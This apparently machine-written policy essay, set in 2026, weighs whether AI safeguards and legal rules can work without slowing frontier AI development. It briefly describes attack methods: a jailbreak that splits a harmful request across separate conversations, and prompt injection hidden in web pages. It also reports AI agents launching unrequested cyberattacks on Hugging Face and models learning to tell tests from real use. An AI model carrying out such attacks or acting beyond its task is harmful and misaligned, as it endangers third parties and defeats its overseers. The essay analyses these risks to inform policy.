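# Can AI safeguards be made effective without slowing development?

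## What AI safeguards are and what the dispute is about

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Engineers build technical safeguards into a model or around it, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Legislatures create legal safeguards, which are duties and penalties, such as an obligation to report accidents. People who agree that advanced AI brings large benefits still disagree about whether these measures can make it safe at the current pace of development. They also disagree about how much money and time the measures take and how much they reduce AI's usefulness.

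The argument is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and discuss a diagnosis, while a narrow one might only play chess. That level of capability keeps rising, which makes frontier models hard to define in law, so California's legislators set a numerical threshold. Their 2025 statute covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. This threshold measures the size of the training run, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

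A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

### Technical safeguards

Before training a model, developers can filter dangerous material out of its training data to keep it from learning some things. A model that has read no virology papers will probably be less help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main technical safeguards and judges them useful but imperfect. It found that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Filtering is expensive at the scale of modern training data, and filters make mistakes. A vaccine researcher may also need the same virology that could help someone do harm.

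The next safeguard is safety training, in which people usually rate the model's answers and further training pushes it toward the kind they rated well. But human approval is only a proxy for good behavior, and models that learn from it sometimes flatter the user. Developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and some are very simple. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a car thief who asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires have to touch in another, so that neither question looks alarming. Attackers tend to stay ahead because developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it. One crowdsourced project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

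A developer can add classifiers, which are separate programs that read a trained model's inputs or outputs and block what they judge harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. Classifiers need extra computing power, and they sometimes produce false refusals, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. Some false refusals are hard to avoid because a civil servant and a terrorist might ask an identically worded question about the weak points of a country's defenses against biological attack.

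Developers monitor how people use a model so they can ban accounts that show signs of malicious use. In principle, this can catch a car thief whose two questions look more suspicious together than separately, but some misuse remains difficult to detect. Bans can also lock out researchers who attack models to make them safer. Developers also monitor the model itself. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a second program can scan that text for signs of deception. Some AI systems, called agents, take actions such as running code or sending email. Developers can also restrict what agents can access, a practice called sandboxing.

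A company can also control who gets access to a model. It can keep the model private, offer it through an app or a programming interface, release it to progressively larger groups, or publish the weights for everyone. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Such models help researchers, small firms and speakers of minority languages, and they let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer's classifiers and account bans do not apply to a copy on somebody else's computer, a user can undo the safety training with more training, and nobody can recall the release. Data filtering is more durable, because restoring knowledge is harder than removing a refusal. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses that developers add afterward.

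A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would have the same freedom with a more capable model. Protecting the weights is therefore a safeguard, though it involves ordinary computer and building security more than AI research. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some fixes, such as securing hardware supply chains, would likely take years.

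Because each of these measures sometimes fails, developers use several at once. Many companies also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the policy might require stronger classifiers and tighter security before release. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

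### Legal safeguards

Safety frameworks started as voluntary promises, and disclosure laws now make part of them mandatory. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Disclosure laws let outsiders check whether a company does what it said it would do, but they do not by themselves set a required level of safety for models.

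Incident reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. SB 53 sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people who know about an incident their employer has kept secret.

An audit is a formal review of whether a company meets a standard. Under the July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside reviewers would judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access to a company's systems and staff much as an employee does. Such audits are periodic,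 but an embedded evaluator can watch a model while the company is still building it.

Under pre-release approval, a company may not release a model until a public body, or one it has authorized, permits it. Medicines are regulated this way, with the manufacturer running trials that meet a minimum standard and the license depending on the results. Carpenter (2024) found that this arrangement fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. For example, the regulated product is hard to define, and it is hard to assign probabilities to the harms. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the AI company Anthropic nonetheless proposed a version in June 2026, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the difference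 in speed between AI and political institutions to Tolkien's hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, a very slow tree.

Liability lets a court make a developer pay after its model causes harm, and that prospect gives the developer a reason to be careful beforehand. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI firms. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, and it contains a preemption provision, under which federal law overrides state law. Such a statute could therefore add some safeguards while removing existing ones.

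### What it means for a safeguard to be effective

People can disagree about whether a safeguard works because they have different opponents in mind. The lowest standard is stopping casual misuse by someone who gives up after a try or two. Hosting sites meet this standard fairly well when they take down open-weight models altered for harmful purposes, but this does little to stop someone who knows where to find another copy.

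A skilled attacker will try many times and needs to succeed only once. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Bengio and colleagues report that, by developers' own figures, the rate at which these attacks succeed within ten attempts fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. Whether a safeguard works well enough depends on what an attacker can do after getting past it. One success in a hundred may be tolerable if the result is an insulting poem, but it is much harder to accept if the result is help making nerve agents.

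The remaining standard is whether safeguards prevent harm that nobody asked the model to cause. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A classifier that looks for malicious requests is of limited use when the request is innocent and the problem is how the model carries it out. Sandboxing, reading the model's reasoning and requiring human sign-off address this problem more directly, but a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require acting on the outside world, and people who supervise machines tend to trust them too much. This kind of effectiveness is also hard to test, because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

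### What it means to slow development

"Slowing" is just as ambiguous. It can mean adding a running cost to each product, delaying one release, or making capabilities grow more slowly.

A classifier continually uses computing power and occasionally annoys a paying customer. A round of testing before launch mostly takes time, which delays the release. The safety tax is researchers' term for what a developer gives up to use a safeguard, whether money, computing power, capability or time. Slowing capability growth is different because it makes the best model in existence a year from now less capable than it would otherwise have been. Pacing means deliberately slowing that growth, without stopping it, so that safeguards can catch up.

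A US executive order of June 2026 shows how a safeguard can delay a model's release without slowing development. It set up a 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine a company's most cyber-capable models before launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the agencies cannot block a launch. If a company takes part and holds every model back for the full 30 days, its customers get each model a month late, which may cost it sales. But the gap between launches stays the same, because every launch date moves by the same amount. The engineers can keep training the next model during the review and can use the finished one to help them.

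A company's internal use of its finished models matters more than it did a few years ago because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. A review that also barred internal use would start to slow the growth of AI capabilities. A review of public releases mostly wouldn't, unless the company lost enough sales to cut its budget for computing power. Pre-release testing could therefore delay a model's launch without slowing the development of the technology.

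### The three positions

Some people think safeguards and rapid development are compatible because companies and governments can add protections as they build, much as carmakers added seat belts while continuing to make faster cars. Others think the harms are overstated, or that the remedies are worse than the harms because rules protect incumbents and delay benefits while adding little safety. A third group thinks safeguards work, but that capabilities now advance too fast for safeguards to keep up unless development slows.

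These are positions on the whole question, and a person can draw on more than one. President Trump drew on two in September 2026, when he played down the risks, rejected a slowdown and said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*).

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei (2026) favors pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), writing for the research group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

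Skepticism about the harms or the remedies takes two forms that deserve different treatment. A day after the remarks that Ingham covered, Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He dismissed the harm without offering anything that can be checked.

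The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that it is unclear how officials could certify a model as safe, because developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It also argues that compliance costs fall harder on startups than on established firms. Evidence could support or undermine both claims. The point about hallucinations seems to show that certification cannot be perfect, but it doesn't settle whether certification would be worth having. The institute itself grants that certification could reduce some risks.

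### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The public argument about slowing AI took its present shape on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, a certification system and liability for harm caused by AI. Their proposals included most of the legal safeguards under discussion today.

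The letter called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, says the organizers did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

The labs did not pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world and there was little to learn from studying them for longer. This objection is to the letter's timing more than its principle, and Amodei now wants development to slow.

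After that, governments adopted rules piecemeal. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. That same autumn, the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 134,000 people have signed.

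In 2026 the heads of AI companies joined the call to slow down. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Amodei published the pacing essay on September 12, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend that pacing would be "well worth this cost". Trump rejected a slowdown the same weekend, and the report of the Senate draft came out that Monday. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's newer framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

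## The case that safeguards and fast development can go together

Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described a proposed standards body for AI as a way to "keep people safe without impacting progress". This is the strongest version of the view that safeguards and rapid development are compatible. A more cautious version is that safeguards take some time, but the delay is short or the benefits make up for it. Both versions draw on four arguments about trust, competition, narrow rules and defensive technology.

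### Safety helps adoption

Customers, insurers and voters accept a technology more readily if they trust it, and safeguards help earn that trust. If both are true, a developer with good safeguards will sell more and meet less political opposition. It will then have more money and more freedom to build its next model, so safeguards would speed up development.

The clearest support for this case is public demand for safeguards, but it is weak evidence. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, 80% of US adults want government rules on AI safety, even if AI then advances more slowly. These adults are accepting a slowdown, whereas the argument depends on safeguards leading them to adopt AI faster.

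Customers also reward only the kinds of safety they notice. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak account details. It has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, since nearly all of that harm would fall on other people. But the bank will notice if stronger classifiers make the model refuse more of its harmless requests. An insurer also has little reason to care about the pathogen unless a court could make its client pay for the harm. So the argument is stronger for ordinary product safety than for catastrophic risks.

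Rules can even drive away the customers they are meant to reassure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for AI systems that materially affected people's access to services or jobs. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this burden might discourage some companies from using AI at all.

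### Competition can reward safety

Competition gives companies a reason to cut corners, but Amodei argues that it can also push them to be more responsible, in what he calls a "race to the top". Researchers and customers prefer responsible companies, so rivals copy those companies' practices to attract them. If this works, safety standards rise while everyone keeps building.

Amodei explained in November 2026 how hiring can make other companies more interested in Anthropic's responsible practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because they liked one of these practices. When one accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice influenced their decision. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a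 similar effect. Safety techniques can also spread without this pressure, because rivals can adopt whatever Anthropic publishes.

Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits to "a real tension". The leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that isn't leading still has some influence, he adds. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

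This is one executive's account of private conversations, and it makes his company look good. It is also vague about whether the rivals adopted the practice or only became interested in it. The mechanism is most believable for practices that candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a safety framework, and less believable for practices that take months. If one company spends three extra months testing a model, its rivals may lose a few recruits by skipping those tests, but they gain three months. Researchers have built formal models of this kind of race.

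Amodei no longer relies on the race to the top alone. In the same essay, he calls for legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace frontier AI development.

### Rules can be narrow

The most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in models that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop. Few companies can afford this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States in 2025. A law could be limited to those companies and to a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Startups, hospitals and university researchers would carry on as before, so the law would not affect most innovation.

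Recent proposals try to draw this line with numerical thresholds. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million a year in training costs.

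Thresholds based on training compute go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better when it has more computing power to reason with. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They would therefore apply rules to companies based on spending, for instance $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They acknowledge that this would miss dangerous models from smaller developers if dangerous capabilities became widespread, and say they "do not have any very good answer" to this.

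A bigger weakness is that the few companies under these rules are the ones advancing the frontier. A law could exempt 99% of AI companies and still slow the growth of frontier capabilities by slowing the other 1%. Narrow rules place little burden on most of the economy, but their effect on frontier development depends on what they require.

Safety rules may also protect the companies they cover from new competitors. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes the related complaint that the big companies had read the federal government's unpublished review rules, while most open-source developers had not.

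Other critics object to the choice of risks. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a focus on catastrophe leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which drive most existing AI regulation. It considers this focus defensible but convenient for developers. Gondwe (2026) makes a similar criticism of Google in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) does deal with everyday harms, but separately and mostly through existing laws. For example, it would require chatbots to follow special procedures when a child mentions self-harm.

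### Defensive technology can come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But the order in which technologies arrive matters. A vaccine that exists before an engineered virus spreads will save far more people than one that arrives a year later. Governments and companies can influence the order by choosing what to fund. If they advance protective technology quickly enough, perhaps they can let AI advance quickly too.

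Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a defensive form of acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted people to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as those that improve cybersecurity or clean indoor air to reduce the spread of disease.

Bostrom and Buterin both considered slowing some technologies as well as accelerating others. Bostrom's principle calls for slowing dangerous technologies, so anyone who uses it to argue against a slowdown leaves out half of it. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered a worldwide mechanism that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

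AI companies have adopted the protective half of this approach, which is strengthening defenses. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks the government to make defensive capabilities grow faster than offensive ones, partly by investing in AI-based biodefense and cybersecurity. Anthropic devotes the second part of its framework to making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

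One difficulty is that the same model can help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the engineer who repairs them and to the criminal who exploits them. A developer can release the model to defenders first, but the defenders then have to write the repairs and get everyone to install them, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Physical defenses take longer. Anthropic itself says that stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to build. If dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner than that, these defenses will be ready in time only if defenders started early enough or someone delays the capabilities. Stockpiles would also do little to protect against a model that its developer couldn't control.

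### Five designs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a design for federal rules in June 2026, and ARI published one in August. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is a year older and is more about whom to regulate than how. Most of these authors have an interest in the outcome. The three companies sell frontier models, ARI campaigns for AI rules, and Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

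| Design | Who tests | Who can block a release | How long it takes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Outside auditors, who at first check only procedures | Nobody has an express power to | Yearly audits; a later version adds a review of up to 30 days | The industry |
| OpenAI | A federal testing center | Nobody | A legal deadline of unspecified length | Taxpayers fund the center; developers hire yearly auditors |
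| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator | Possibly an agency, directly or through a court | No fixed wait; risk reports at least every six months | Government or a pooled industry fund, among other options |
| ARI | Government examiners, with private verifiers later | The government for 72 hours, then a court | Continuous examination, with no fixed wait | Government at first; developers pay for private verifiers |
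| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Google models its proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokerage firms, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Under the proposal, auditors would first check whether each AI developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors finalized their report, which would go confidentially to the standards body. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. The white paper describes the standards body's rules as binding, but Walker calls the audits voluntary in the announcement.

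In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a version with more testing. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The tests would cover dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Like the federal government's existing voluntary review, which is equally long, the testing would mostly delay launches rather than development.

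Self-regulation may work worse in AI than in finance. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI equivalent might start with a handful and so be easier for its members to capture. Federal backing is also uncertain. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, September 28, 2026) reported that the three companies were planning their own body after first wanting federal oversight. A body that the companies created alone would depend on their continued consent, whereas FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law.

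OpenAI proposes making testing compulsory but leaving the release decision to the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. This limits the delay, but the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. It suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. It also points out that disclosure and later lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

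Anthropic goes further, but its proposal is weaker than its comparison with aviation suggests. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought binding rules would probably miss the most important risks, because nobody knew what form those risks would take. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to give the government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Anthropic's framework presents this power as one of several options. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under one proposed limit, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk and would need a listed violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries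 passengers, whereas under this framework a developer in good standing could release a model without waiting for permission.

ARI's design would give the government more power than the other designs do. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's release, a company's internal use of it, or even its development. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also says that if the parties dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. A long dispute could therefore slow capability growth as well as delay a product.

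Even without these rules, developers may not be free to release frontier models. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks their release based on unspecified criteria. A developer might lose less time under a strict rule it can plan for than under a vague one.

Evaluators may not be independent if developers pay them, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. ARI would pass developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether private evaluators are necessary, since the government could test the models of roughly five companies itself. A draft House bill implies a CAISI budget of about $100 million a year, but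 the institute expects a shortage of experts, whom AI companies can pay more.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave these choices open because they are unsure of the answers and might disagree with each other. Their approach could support anything from disclosure rules to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They argue that regulating companies works better than regulating models because developers keep modifying and combining models, so it is hard to say when a new one exists. Regulating companies would also cover risks outside any particular model, such as a spy on the staff. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but they think courts could spot this easily because so few companies would be involved.

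The designs also differ on preemption. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks, which would spare developers from following several sets of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own framework, and ARI would let states set higher standards.

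The lighter designs may avoid slowing development partly because they require little that is new. Google notes that most frontier developers already have safety frameworks, and the first audits it proposes would hold each company to its own framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed to gain traction. A company loses little time complying with a rule that copies its own policy, but such a rule is also unlikely to stop a release the company wants to make.

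## The case that the harms are overstated or the remedies worse

Critics of AI safeguards make at least five claims: the severe harms will not happen, AI spreads slowly enough for societies to adapt, delay causes deaths, warnings about AI benefit the companies issuing them, and governments would regulate badly. People often conflate them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's technology advisory board, used three of them within four days in September 2026. But evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, proof that a company profits from a warning would not show that the warning is false.

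### The severe harms will not happen

Trump downplayed the harms of AI to reporters in Ireland on September 13, blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He didn't say who these forces were or why the things wouldn't happen. The next day, Trump's adviser Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On September 16, Sacks blamed public concern on advocacy campaigns and media coverage, which he called a "fear-mongering playbook" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*).

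These remarks are about the people who worry, and they contain almost no evidence about AI. A warning can frighten people and still be true, as when anti-smoking campaigns warned that cigarettes cause cancer.

The administration has also acted as though some of the harms could happen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that AI companies must own their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). If AI is powerful enough to decide a contest between the United States and China, it's odd to be sure that it can't do severe damage by accident.

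Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford, rejects a popular fear that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called this "complete and absolute nonsense". But he does think AI has risks that deserve public attention. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he considers agents a different matter, and he worries about cybersecurity and product liability.

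Kaplan is probably right to reject that story, but many of the people calling for a slowdown are worried about something else. Superville and Tang report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, says developers are building a powerful mind "without understanding what it wants". Even without being conscious or resentful, an AI system could cause harm by pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But that unauthorized cyberattack was very far from human extinction, and it doesn't show that AI will ever cause extinction.

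A catastrophe would refute the claim, but too late for the refutation to be useful. Some less terrible events would also count heavily against it. For example, an agent might escape its developer's control outside a test and do serious damage before anyone could stop it, or police might find that a novice had made a working biological weapon with a model's help. Kaplan's narrower claim about extinction could still be true after both events, but Trump's could not.

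### AI is an ordinary technology that spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the second claim in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They don't dismiss AI or its harms. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, both of which changed most people's lives. In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

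They argue that a new AI method has little effect on the world by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organizations have to change how they work. Each step takes time. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity at first, and its productivity gains took nearly 40 years to show up in national statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

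Safety slows the process further. The essay describes a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting what a doctor had already noticed. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car can't safely learn by crashing millions of times.

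Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so it is better evidence about how adoption starts than about where it stands today.

"AI as Normal Technology," a paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's economic effects will take decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. It also argues that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. If so, slowing research would do little for safety, and governments should regulate dangerous uses as they appear. For example, after a sudden stock market crash in 2010 that automated trading was thought to have contributed to, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading.

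For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* favors resilience, which means strengthening defenses throughout society so that one failure does less damage. Narayanan's slides on the paper describe the state of preparation as "We have work to do but we're on track." According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the paper objects to overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but its argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

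Slow adoption of AI by institutions doesn't slow attackers. A criminal can start using an AI system today, though a hospital might spend three years deciding whether to buy one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. They say their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, but on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how much governments help the defenders.

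They wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from releasing some models.

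Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such extraordinary measures are burdensome and wouldn't work for long. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent constraint. Its core techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months.

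This is a good argument against relying on permanent restrictions, but it is much weaker against temporary ones. If rivals need six months to catch up, holding back a model that is good at hacking gives defenders six months to fix their software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept something close to this. They put voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures and say it could give defenders more time if done well.

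Resilience takes time to build, as other defenses do, and the two authors admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defenses against AI risk in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and announced a nonprofit to study how societies adapt to AI. They argue that societies can adapt if governments do a lot of work that they mostly haven't done yet. People who cite "normal technology" as a reason to do nothing leave out that condition.

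These arguments are fairly easy to test. Narayanan predicts in a separate note that automating every task in most cognitive jobs still wouldn't cause a sudden break, because people would continue to do the work that falls between tasks and can't be written down as instructions. That prediction would fail if an AI company automated all its research tasks and its progress then suddenly multiplied. The argument about misuse would be weakened if attackers gained ground even after governments had spent heavily on resilience.

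In his note, Narayanan also concedes to people who want a slowdown that human control could break down in a closed loop, where AI builds its own successors without people. He thinks this loop is a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. His position is close to Amodei's call for speed limits on recursive self-improvement, although Narayanan doubts that AI is near that point.

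### Delay costs lives and growth

The investor Marc Andreessen made the third claim most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented a form of murder. JD Vance, the US vice president, made a milder argument in the same direction at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

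By September 2026 Vance sounded more cautious. He told reporters that there are "obviously risks to AI" and that he wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). He still opposed a slowdown and said Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). In October, three weeks after endorsing pacing, Altman said that the world "should accept some harm from AI" because of its benefits (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026). Altman's two positions are compatible, since someone can tolerate ordinary accidents for the sake of the benefits and still want more time to prevent a disaster.

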